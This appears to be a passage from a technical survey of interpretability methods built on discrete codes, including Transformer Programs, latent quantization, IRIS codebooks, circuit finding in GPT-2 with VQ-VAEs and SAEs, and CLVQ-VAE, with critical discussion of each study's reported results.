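The largest related model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and restricts its activations much less extensively. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add a single module between the transformer and its output layer. The module expresses the final activation in terms of labelled concepts from a library of more than 33,000, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score came within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized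 models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller training runs, the penalty for adding the module didn't grow as the models became larger.

These results are encouraging for interpretable models in general, but they don't show that Codebook Features would scale as well. The concepts in Steerling-8B have variable strengths, and the layers before the module are still continuous. None of these larger models uses codebooks throughout the network with codes that are only on or off.

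## Networks trained with discrete states from the start

Codebook Features adds codes to a network already trained without them. A network can also use discrete states from its first training step, and its designers can then restrict what a state may stand for and which components may read it. Three systems trained this way are a transformer that can be converted into Python code, an image autoencoder in which each latent dimension has its own small set of values, and an agent that plays a survival game. Their states differ greatly in readability, so comparing them helps show which constraints make a discrete state meaningful.

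### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that a fixed procedure can turn into Python programs. They built on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An earlier tool, Tracr, compiles human-written RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues instead learned the weights through training, but restricted the network so that whatever it learns corresponds to a program.

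One restriction is that each component writes to its own coordinates in the residual stream instead of adding its output to a shared vector. This makes the stream a list of named variables. Most are categorical, meaning that a variable takes one of k values and is stored as k coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. If all the components are categorical attention heads, each head adds one variable, so a model with L layers of H heads has 2 + L × H variables in total.

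The attention heads are also restricted. An ordinary head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see, then copies a weighted mixture of information. A categorical head in a Transformer Program works in three steps:

- It reads exactly one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value to copy.
- A learned table, the predicate, gives the one key value that each query value matches.
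- The head copies the value from a single matching position, the nearest if there are several. If there is no match, it copies from the marker at the start of the sequence.

The output is again one of k values. Other heads count matching positions. Each MLP reads two variables and acts as a lookup table. A final classifier chooses an answer by adding up a learned weight for each variable. These weights are real numbers, so the last step is not discrete.

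Discrete choices have no useful gradient, so the network trains with random mixtures of the options. A temperature that falls from 3.0 to 0.01 gradually concentrates each mixture on one option. After training, each choice is fixed to its most probable option, and each predicate is converted to Python as a series of if-statements.

### A learned program, step by step

In the simplest task, the input alternates letters and numbers, as in a1b2b2a. The network has to predict the number that followed the last letter earlier in the input, which is 1 in this example, or answer "unknown" if the letter is new. Friedman and colleagues used two layers with one head each, and the learned program got every test example right.

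In the first head, the query and the key are both positions. Each position matches the one before it, and the head copies the token from there:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At position 7 the token is "a", so the head attends to position 2, where the first head's output was "a", and copies the token there, 1. At position 3 the letter "b" is new, so nothing matches and the head copies the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". Ordinary language models contain similar pairs of heads, known as induction heads.

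The code also has a mistake at position 9, where the first head attends to position 0 instead of position 8. The training sequences have ten tokens, numbered from 0, so position 9 is the last one and the second head never uses the result. An accuracy test can't reveal the mistake, but it is visible in the if-statements.

### Accuracy on tokens and on whole answers

Friedman and colleagues then tested their models on seven algorithmic tasks, with sequences of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for tasks with brackets. On five of the tasks, over 99 per cent of the output tokens were correct. But one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, so Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, also counted how often the whole answer was right. The last column gives their best results after they changed the training data and, for some tasks, the model size or training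 length.

| Task | Tokens, 2023 | Tokens, 2026 | Whole answers, 2026 | Whole answers after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% |
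| Count symbols with equal frequency | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100.00% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% |
| Add, with place hints | – | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% |

These results are from the best runs, and performance varies considerably with the random starting point. On the task of counting symbols with equal frequency, whole-answer accuracy in the first round ranged from 32.0 to 97.5 per cent.

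Lee and colleagues found an error in a symbol-counting program that had made no mistakes on its test set. Given seven 4s, it output "six". Its code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but the classifier had no label for "seven" because no training example had that answer. A second program with the same architecture failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained models answered every possible input correctly. An ordinary network could also be tested on every possible input, but it would be harder to tell whether an error came from the counting or from the output.

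Longer programs are much harder to understand. The one for ranking symbols by frequency has more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to the classifier. One component had correctly counted four 4s, but the weights on that count lowered the score for the right answer, 3, from 15.9 to 7.3, and the score for 4 only from 15.8 to 14.4. They could explain this one error, but not how the program ranks symbols in general. The difficulty is in how the program combines the count, whose meaning is clear, with everything else.

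### Words instead of symbols

One variable with a few dozen values can't represent a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so for language tasks the network learns several categorical variables for each word. The program for finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles used four variables with 32 values each. Its F1 score was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a method that gives each word its most frequent label. The program and the transformer were both small and, apart from pretrained word embeddings, learned only from the task's training data.

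Four text classification tasks were less demanding. On film reviews, the Transformer Program classified 77.9 per cent correctly, the standard transformer 77.2 per cent, and a simple method that ignores word order 77.8 per cent. The simple method was clearly worse only at classifying questions, where it scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 85.6 for the Transformer Program and 88.6 for the standard transformer.

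The name-finding program is readable in places. One head copies a variable from the previous word, and the classifier scores place names higher when that variable has the value shared by "at" and "In". But the same value also covers "Saturday" and "match". Another value groups Australia, France, Spain and England, while a third groups "up", "no", "newsroom" and "Attendance". As with the codes in other codebooks, some of these learned values have an obvious theme and others don't. The algorithmic programs avoid much of this problem because many of their variables hold tokens, positions or counts, which people already understand.

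### Simple programs that training fails to find

When Friedman and colleagues raised both the vocabulary size and the sequence length from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for all kinds of network, but most for Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, they were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than standard transformers.

The main obstacle is training rather than the restrictions themselves. A person can write a Transformer Program that reverses a sequence using two layers of one head each. The first head finds the end of the sequence, an MLP subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the token from the resulting position. For sequences of 8 tokens, the best trained program had three layers of eight heads each and 713 lines, even after automatic shortening.

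To see where training went wrong, Friedman and colleagues set parts of a two-layer network to the known solution and trained the rest, three times for each combination, on sequences of up to 16 tokens. From a fully random start, the network got about 24 per cent of tokens right. When both heads' predicates and every component's choice of input variables were set in advance, it reached 99.9 per cent in two runs and 80.8 per cent in the third. Accuracy was still around 95 per cent when the network also had to learn the MLP's choice of variables. But accuracy fell to between 14 and 44 per cent when it had to learn any one of three of the four settings in the attention heads. Having to learn the fourth, the first head's predicate, reduced accuracy less. The right attention pattern is apparently hard to learn even when almost everything else is in place.

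Accuracy can also fall sharply when the mixtures used in training become discrete choices. Partway through training on addition, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5 per cent of whole answers right, while the program Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got 14.2 per cent.

### Successors

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed how the mixtures sharpen and let heads blend the strict matching rule with graded scores. Accuracy on ranking by frequency rose from 76.4 to 80.8 per cent, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. Their largest gain was on counting symbols with equal frequency, where accuracy rose from 66.8 to 91.8 per cent, still below the 98.4 per cent that Friedman and colleagues had reported with the original method. When Lee and colleagues tried these changes on frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.8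 to 65.0 per cent. Scaling remains difficult, and the adaptive version reversed sequences with 59 per cent accuracy when the vocabulary size and sequence length were both 16.

The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Weights to Code*, keeps the choice of connections discrete but lets the variables be real numbers. Each head copies a number from one position, and each small MLP reads two numbers. A search then finds a short formula that fits the MLP's inputs and outputs, and this formula replaces the MLP. On the task of telling whether two bits x and y differ, the extracted program simplified to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right. Extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks and also handled moving averages and falling objects, where the quantities are continuous. All these tasks are small, and Zhang and colleagues note that some computations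 may need more layers as the input gets longer. Still, the result suggests that a program can be readable without restricting its variables to a finite set of values, as long as each component reads only a few well-defined variables.

Discrete training may not be necessary. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary small transformers as programs, then removed every part they could while keeping at least 90 per cent of each program's answers the same. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol shrank from 16.2 million lines to three. Among models that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in training, the method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for models that had not learned to do so, which Huang and colleagues take to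 mean that those models contain no short program.

Full language models are further from this goal. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* describes a 2025 attempt to approximate with rules the features that attention computes in an ordinary language model. Fairly simple rules worked for some features, but other features were hard to describe concisely.

### Latent quantization

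In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) pursued a different kind of readability called disentanglement, which means separately recovering the few independent factors that an image depends on, without labels. For an image of a simulated robot scene, these factors include camera height, wall colour and object scale.

Their autoencoder has a middle layer of a few numbers, also called latents. Each latent j has its own small codebook V_j, usually of ten learned values, and a lookup rounds the encoder's output e_j to the nearest one:

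z_j = the value v in V_j for which |e_j − v| is smallest

Hsu and colleagues round each number separately, as finite scalar quantization does, but their levels are learned rather than fixed. They train with the straight-through gradient and the extra losses of a VQ-VAE, but give those losses much less weight. For a dataset with nine factors, they used 18 latents with ten learned values each, so the 180 values can form 10¹⁸ combinations.

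Each value appears in many combinations, so moving it changes the codes of many images at once. Decoding is easier if the value always represents the same thing, such as a blue wall, regardless of the other 17 latents. In an ordinary codebook of whole vectors, each code can move independently, so nothing encourages this consistency.

Rounding does not guarantee that each latent records a single property. Suppose pictures vary only in colour (red or blue) and size (small or large), and an autoencoder has two latents with two values each. The first latent could record colour and the second size. The second could instead record whether the picture is "small and red or large and blue". Both schemes give every picture its own combination of values, so both allow perfect reconstruction, but in the second scheme the decoder needs both latents to work out the size. Hsu and colleagues therefore add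 unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler functions. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from latents to images will be close to the one that produced the data.

### Measuring disentanglement

Their evaluation uses datasets with known factors. It starts with the normalized mutual information (NMI) of each factor and each latent, which is the share of the uncertainty about the factor that the latent removes, as in HuBERT's PNMI for phones and speech units. Three scores follow:

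- **Modularity** is high if each latent carries information about only one factor. For each latent, divide its largest NMI by the sum of its NMIs. If r is the average of these ratios and n is the number of factors, modularity is (r − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).
- **Compactness** is high if each factor appears in only one latent. The formula is the same with factors and latents exchanged.
- **Explicitness** is the share of the uncertainty about a factor that a linear prediction from all the latents removes, averaged over the factors.

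Suppose the first latent has an NMI of 0.8 with colour and 0.2 with size, and the second has 0 with colour and 0.6 with size. The latent ratios are 0.8 and 1, so r is 0.9 and modularity is 0.8. The factor ratios are 1 for colour and 0.75 for size, which average 0.875, so compactness is 0.75. Explicitness distinguishes the two schemes in the earlier example. It is 1 when the latents record colour and size, and 0.5 with the mixed property, because no linear formula can then predict size better than chance.

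The table gives averages over four image datasets, one of them recorded with a real robot. The β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE are earlier disentanglement methods with continuous latents.

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
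| Latent quantization | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| – one codebook shared by all latents | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| – without weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Discrete codes seem to help by themselves, since the VQ-VAE's modularity is well above the plain autoencoder's. But it is no better than that of the β-VAE, which has continuous latents. Latent quantization without weight decay does only slightly better, so most of its lead depends on weight decay. Weight decay also helps a VQ-VAE. On one dataset it raised the VQ-VAE's modularity to 0.74, above the 0.71 for latent quantization, though latent quantization was ahead on that dataset by an older measure, 0.50 to 0.41.

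Compactness is only moderate, partly because some factors have up to 40 values. Encoding such a factor takes at least two latents with ten values each.

Hsu and colleagues caution that the benchmarks may suit their method too well, because the true factors are discrete and the images almost free of noise. Modularity was 0.95 on the simplest dataset and 0.61 on the images of the real robot. They also say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does.

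### The codes of a game-playing agent

IRIS is an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change. A VQ-VAE turns each frame of a game into codes, and a transformer predicts the next codes. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined whether these codes stood for things in the game. They trained IRIS with a codebook of 512 codes on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and recorded 127,434 transitions from one frame to the next over 714 episodes.

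They used Grad-CAM to make heatmaps of the image regions associated with each code in use. Grad-CAM uses activations and gradients to score regions by their influence on a chosen part of a network. About 90 per cent of the heatmaps contained only zeros. Discarding these left 205,231 heatmaps for 477 codes.

Eaton and colleagues cut out the high-scoring regions and passed the crops through ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. If a code stood for water, its crops should all show water and produce similar activations in ResNet50. For each code, they averaged these activations and measured the cosine similarity between each crop's activation and the average. They did the same for randomly chosen crops.

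Most codes were hardly more consistent than the random crops. A handful had a recognisable theme, such as grass, water, stone or the numbers in the agent's inventory, but some of these had crops that didn't fit. Others had several separate clusters of crops. Looking at codes that occurred together revealed only a few more themes.

Eaton and colleagues attribute the result to what the codes were trained to do. The decoder has to reconstruct the whole image from a combination of codes, so it doesn't matter whether a cow has its own code or is spread over several. The encoder is also deep enough for every code to depend on the entire image, so a code for the top left corner can carry information about the bottom right.

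### Whether the codes or the measurements failed

The empty heatmaps are a serious weakness of the study. Judging by the figures, each frame had about 16 heatmaps, of which fewer than two were usable. The decoder builds the whole frame from the codes, so it is unlikely that nine tenths of the codes had no influence. Grad-CAM normally discards negative influence, which may explain some of the empty heatmaps. It is also unclear what the remaining heatmaps measure. Eaton and colleagues describe them as showing the regions that led IRIS to select a code, but they applied Grad-CAM at the decoder's input, after IRIS had selected the code.

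ResNet50 may have added to the problem. It was trained on photographs, so it might represent all small crops of simple game graphics similarly. The random crops would then score high, leaving little room for a meaningful code to score higher. One could check this by cropping known objects and testing whether ResNet50 separates grass from water.

Neither objection fully explains the result. The method found some codes with a clear theme, so it can detect consistency at least when the theme is obvious. Readers can also inspect the published crops, many of which have nothing apparent in common. Mentzer and colleagues, who did not use heatmaps, also found no fixed visual concepts in the codes of two other image models. Many IRIS codes therefore probably lack a simple visual meaning, but the share of such codes is uncertain. A stronger test would be to swap one code for another and see what changes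 in the decoded frame and the transformer's predictions.

The study covers one agent in one game, which is enough to show that vector quantization does not always produce interpretable codes. Its broader suggestion that vector quantization may be fundamentally insufficient depends more on the argument about reconstruction than on this one case.

### What ties a state to a meaning

That argument also applies outside games, as the colour and size example shows. A codebook limits the number of possible states, but it does not determine which of the equally accurate ways of using them the network will learn. The states will make sense to people only if something else favours a readable way of using them.

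In the algorithmic Transformer Programs, the discrete states get much of their meaning from the input. Tokens and positions have a meaning before training starts, and an attention head can only match and copy them. Latent quantization starts without such symbols and relies on a preference for simple decoders instead. IRIS had neither predefined symbols nor this preference, and its codes were trained for a decoder that could combine them in any way.

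Designers can also train for readability directly. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a language model that reasons in discrete codes instead of words. A separate decoder learns to translate the codes back into written reasoning steps, without interfering with the language model's representations. A good translation shows only that the codes contain enough information to recover the text. The model may still use them in some other way when it works out its answer.

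The evidence for particular constraints is uneven. Hsu and colleagues removed them one at a time, but Transformer Programs and IRIS differ in their data, tasks and evaluation methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one constraint. One could retrain IRIS with strong weight decay and a separate codebook for each latent, then compare its codes with the true game state recorded by the simulator.

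## Tracing computation through codes in several layers

If a single code represents the activation in each layer, one run of a language model becomes a short string of symbols. At the last token of a prompt, the residual stream of GPT-2 small passes through 13 states of 768 numbers each, one after the embedding and one after each of the 12 layers. Replacing each state with a code reduces these 9,984 numbers to 13 codes. Researchers can count the codes, feed them to a decision tree, or look for codes in early layers that predict codes in later ones. They hope to automatically find circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

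### A task with a known circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry out three main steps (layers count from 0):

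1. Duplicate token heads, along with two other kinds of head, detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. The account is incomplete, since it leaves out the MLPs, and removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. Researchers can still use it to check the results of automatic methods.

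### Thirteen codes and a decision tree

In *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, O'Neill (2024) trained a VQ-VAE on GPT-2's activations for 1,000 prompts. Half were indirect-object sentences, and half were random passages from the Pile, a large text dataset. The VQ-VAE replaced the 13 residual-stream vectors at the last token with 13 codes. O'Neill then trained a decision tree to classify each prompt as one of the two kinds from its codes. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions used for any prompt.

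The first trees treated code numbers as quantities, so they could split on whether the last layer's code was above 300, for example. A tree of depth 17 classified 93.5 per cent of test prompts correctly, and a tree of depth two, which used only the last layer's code, classified 93 per cent correctly. But code numbers are arbitrary labels, so code 300 is no more similar to code 301 than to code 12. O'Neill therefore switched to one-hot encoding, which gives every combination of layer and code its own yes-or-no variable. A tree of depth six then classified every test prompt correctly.

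We learn little from this perfect score about how GPT-2 finds the indirect object, because the negative examples were too easy. Every indirect-object prompt stops just before a name, while a random passage seldom does. A code that means "a name comes next" can separate most of the prompts even if it contains no information about which name. O'Neill found such a code, number 459 in the last layer, in more than 40 per cent of the indirect-object prompts. When O'Neill decoded it and converted the result into predicted words, the top ten were all names. The test prompts came from the same two sources as the training prompts, so the shortcut worked for them too.

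### Harder negative examples

O'Neill then replaced the random passages with sentences that begin with two people, such as John and Mary, but have a third person, Charlie, do the giving. Both kinds of prompt now had the same form and ended before a name, but the new negatives repeated no name, so there was no name to rule out. O'Neill also coded the output of each attention and MLP block separately, because the residual stream at any layer contains everything that earlier layers added. Each prompt then had 26 codes from a codebook of 32, which carry at most 130 bits.

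A tree of depth five classified 89 per cent of these prompts correctly, a lower score than before but a more informative one, because the tree could no longer rely on whether a name came next. The most informative code came from the attention output of layer 8, which contains two of the four S-inhibition heads. O'Neill also swapped activations between runs on eight prompts. Among the attention layers, layer 8 had the largest positive effect on the model's preference for the right name.

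O'Neill traced the computation backwards by taking the most informative code and training a new tree to predict whether it would occur from the codes in earlier layers. Repeating this back to the first layer gave a path through six attention layers and no MLPs. All six layers contain a head from the known circuit. O'Neill estimated the probability of such a match by chance at about 0.02 per cent, assuming 8 of 24 blocks contain circuit heads.

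That assumption makes the match look more impressive than it is. The 26 heads lie in every attention layer except layer 1, so six of the 12 attention layers picked at random would all contain such heads half the time. The match seems improbable mostly because of the absence of MLPs. That absence isn't clearly a success, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. A code in one layer can also predict a later code without causing it.

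Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, show that a good predictor of failure on the same task can be misleading. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts and looked for SAE latents in layer 8 that separated its failures from its successes. The best was a latent for cryptographic keys, which was active almost only when the object that changed hands was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. But removing the latent did not help, and the model got two of the 45 right instead of three. A classifier that used the raw activations predicted failures about as well as one that used the best 100 latents, with AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.927. In four further samples of prompts, other latents ranked highest.

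O'Neill's trees need the same checks. O'Neill tried the tracing method on raw activations and got a path that matched the known circuit less well, but those trees could use only one coordinate at a time, so a linear probe would be a stronger baseline. O'Neill also had not yet found a way to test the code in layer 8 by changing only that code, so the swapping experiment is evidence that the layer plays a role, but not that the code does.

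### Counting codes in each attention head

A commenter asked what a simple baseline would score, and O'Neill agreed that the method needed a proper measure of which components it found and missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) provided such a measure by scoring individual heads instead of whole layers. It also replaced the VQ-VAE with an SAE and used the SAE's strongest latent as the code. If three latents have strengths of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9, the code is 2 because the second latent is the strongest. The SAE is trained as usual, since the code is chosen only after training.

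Their method has four steps:

1. Average each head's output over all positions in a prompt.
2. Train an SAE with 200 latents on the head outputs from just ten prompts, five that need the circuit and five similar ones that don't.
3. Assign each head one code per prompt on a larger set, with up to 250 prompts of each kind.
4. Score each head by the number of its codes that occur only in prompts that need the circuit.

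For example, a head that uses codes 3, 7 and 9 when the circuit is needed and codes 3 and 5 otherwise gets a score of 2. Another version of the method counts, for pairs of heads, the combinations of codes that occur only in prompts that need the circuit.

O'Neill and Bui tested both versions on three tasks with known circuits: identifying indirect objects, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The table compares them with three earlier methods that estimate how much each component matters to the output. It gives the AUROC for ranking heads in the known circuit above other heads.

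| Task | Codes in single heads | Best rival | Codes in pairs of heads | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Later year | 0.832 | 0.811 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Python documentation | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.972 |

The codes beat the rival methods on two tasks and lost on the third. Some of the leads are small. On the year task, the single-head score led by 0.021 but varied by 0.058 between runs. Speed is the clearer advantage. The method takes seconds on GPT-2 small, while ACDC, one of the rivals, takes hours.

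For indirect objects, the method selected 40 heads, at least 14 of which are outside the known circuit. O'Neill and Bui tested these heads by replacing the outputs of all others with those from prompts with the subject's name swapped. The right name then scored 3.62 logits higher than the wrong one (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with 3.55 for the full model and 4.11 when only the 26 heads of the known circuit were kept. When random sets of 40 other heads were kept instead, the wrong name scored higher. The 40 selected heads are therefore sufficient for the task, but some may be unnecessary. O'Neill and Bui also chose the cut-off score that best matched the known circuit, which isn't possible when the circuit is unknown, although the best cut-offs for the indirect-object and year tasks were similar.

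They also ranked heads without codes, by how much each head's average output differed between the two kinds of prompt. With ten prompts, this was less accurate than using codes. With about 500, it reached 0.80 to 0.85 on the indirect-object and year tasks, close to the scores for codes, but it got worse on Python documentation. Codes may therefore help most when there are few examples, at least on the indirect-object task, since counting codes also needed all 500 prompts on the year task.

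Easy negatives made O'Neill's decision tree look better, but they also made it harder to find the right heads. When O'Neill and Bui added random Pile passages to the SAE's training data, the AUROC for indirect objects fell. Accuracy on the year task also fell when they used unrelated sentences as the negatives. They suggest that the SAE then has to use codes to represent differences that have nothing to do with the task.

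This method uses codes only to locate a circuit. A head can score highly because its output varies a lot in the relevant prompts, whatever its codes stand for, and O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the codes may be hard to interpret. Locating circuits may not require a learned codebook or dictionary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe circuits as sparsely as SAE latents do.

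### CLVQ-VAE: predicting a higher layer

CLVQ-VAE, the cross-layer VQ-VAE of Garg and colleagues, encodes activations from one layer as codes that help predict activations in a higher layer. It predicts layer 12 from layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa, layer 32 from layer 28 in LLaMA-2-7B, and layer 36 from layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B. The codebook has 400 codes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, uses transcoders with a similar layer-to-layer objective for circuit analysis.

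The encoder mixes the original activation x with a transformed version of it:

z = (1 − α)x + α LN(Wx + b)

LN is layer normalisation, and α is a learned number that can't exceed 0.5. In one model, α rose from about 0.28 to 0.45 during training, so the encoder made small changes at first and larger ones later.

During training, CLVQ-VAE draws a code at random from the five nearest. The probability of each code e is proportional to

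exp(−‖z − e‖² / τ)

where the temperature τ is 1. For the output (3, 0.5) from the earlier examples, the two nearest codes are (4, 0) and (2, 2), at squared distances of 1.25 and 3.25. If the draw is between these two, their probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. A temperature of 2 would make them 73 and 27 per cent. Random sampling made little difference in practice. In RoBERTa on film reviews, codebook perplexity was 211 with five candidates and 207 when the model always took the nearest code.

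The decoder is a six-layer transformer. It receives the codes for all the words in a text and predicts the higher layer's activations for every word at once. It also receives the encoder's unquantized outputs through cross-attention, which lets one sequence draw information from another.

The codes depend on context as well as on the word. In RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and a different one in a positive review. Of the words with the first code, 91 per cent came from negative reviews, while 97 per cent of the words with the second code came from positive ones. On average, 69 per cent of the words assigned to a code came from reviews with the same sentiment, compared with 50 per cent for random assignment. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned to classify these reviews, which probably explains why sentiment is so prominent in the codes.

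### Removing a code's direction

To test whether the codes matter, Garg and colleagues find the word that contributed most to the model's prediction and look up its code c in the lower layer. They then remove the part of the sentence's representation x that lies along this code:

x′ = x − (x·c / ‖c‖²) c

The sentence's representation is the activation of a special marker token in BERT and RoBERTa, and the average activation over all tokens in LLaMA and Qwen. A small network trained on the original representations, called a probe, classifies the sentence before and after the removal. The test therefore measures how the removal affects the probe's classification, not the language model's output.

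The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent. Lower accuracy after removal is better. "Clustering" refers to LACOAT, and the SAE columns show the effect of removing the ten strongest latents.

| Model and data | Before | CLVQ-VAE | One-layer VQ-VAE | Clustering | One-layer SAE | Cross-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, films | 88 | 6 | 6 | 63 | 22 | 44 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91 | 61 | 90 | 56 | 92 | 92 |
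| RoBERTa, news | 73 | 10 | 10 | 39 | 13 | 33 |
| BERT, films | 82 | 53 | 76 | 78 | 74 | 47 |
| BERT, toxicity | 90 | 74 | 81 | 76 | 90 | 83 |
| BERT, news | 75 | 65 | 67 | 67 | 27 | 33 |
| LLaMA, films | 91 | 79 | 80 | 78 | 91 | 91 |
| LLaMA, toxicity | 84 | 79 | 76 | 78 | 84 | 84 |
| LLaMA, news | 89 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen, films | 87 | 61 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 87 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 83 | 58 | 59 | 64 | 85 | 85 |
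| Qwen, news | 89 | 75 | 72 | 75 | 89 | 90 |

CLVQ-VAE has the lowest accuracy in five of the twelve settings, clustering in three, and the one-layer VQ-VAE in two. SAEs have the lowest in the other two, both with BERT. With BERT on the news data, accuracy is 27 per cent for the one-layer SAE and 65 per cent for CLVQ-VAE. But with LLaMA and Qwen, removing SAE latents has almost no effect.

CLVQ-VAE, which predicts a higher layer, beats the one-layer VQ-VAE in five cases, but in four of them by only about one percentage point or less. Predicting a higher layer makes a clear difference only with RoBERTa on toxicity and with BERT on films and toxicity.

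### Accuracy far below chance

In the most striking result, the removal lowered the probe's accuracy for RoBERTa on films from 88 to 6 per cent. The altered representations must still contain the sentiment, in a form that leads the probe to the opposite answer. The task has two classes, so a probe without any information about sentiment would be right about half the time. Reversing every answer of this probe would give 94 per cent accuracy, more than before the removal.

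A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose positive reviews have the representation (4, 1) and negative ones (4, −1), and the probe looks only at the sign of the second coordinate. The first coordinate is something all reviews share. Suppose the code for positive words is (4, 2), which has the same shared part but a stronger sentiment. Removing its direction from (4, 1) leaves

(4, 1) − (18/20)(4, 2) = (0.4, −0.8)

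The probe now classifies the review as negative. By symmetry, removing (4, −2) from a negative review makes the probe classify it as positive. The probe's accuracy falls from 100 to 0 per cent, but a new probe trained on the altered representations could classify every review correctly.

This explanation holds only if the codes have a large part in common. The average cosine similarity between codes is 0.75 in RoBERTa's film codebook and 0.91 in its news codebook, higher than in the other seven codebooks for which Garg and colleagues report it. These are also the two cases where accuracy fell far below chance, which is 25 per cent for news because it has four classes.

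A result from a lower layer also suggests that removing a code's direction can add information about the class. When CLVQ-VAE encoded RoBERTa's layer 4, the removal raised the probe's accuracy on films from 54 to 71 per cent. The removed direction differs from sentence to sentence and depends on the code, so the choice of direction can itself carry information about the sentiment. Garg and colleagues suggest instead that the removal may have eliminated noise.

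Garg and colleagues also compared the assigned code with other codes in use. For RoBERTa on films, removing the direction of another code left accuracy at 62 per cent, and removing a random direction left it at 82. Removing the assigned code had a larger effect than removing another code in eight of nine settings, so removing just any code doesn't explain the drop. However, the other codes tended to be far from the assigned one, and such codes often belong to the opposite class. In the example, removing (4, −2) from the positive review leaves (1.2, 2.4), which still looks positive, so the control is also consistent with reversal. Training a new probe after the removal would show how much information was left.

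### The decoder's second source of information

CLVQ-VAE's decoder receives the unquantized activations from the lower layer as well as the codes, so in principle it could predict the higher layer without using the codes. Garg and colleagues therefore trained another version whose decoder receives only codes. The table gives the probe's accuracy after removal, in per cent, first for the full version and then for the codes-only version.

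| Model | Films | Toxicity | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 6 / 6 | 61 / 52 | 10 / 11 |
| BERT | 53 / 76 | 74 / 88 | 65 / 74 |
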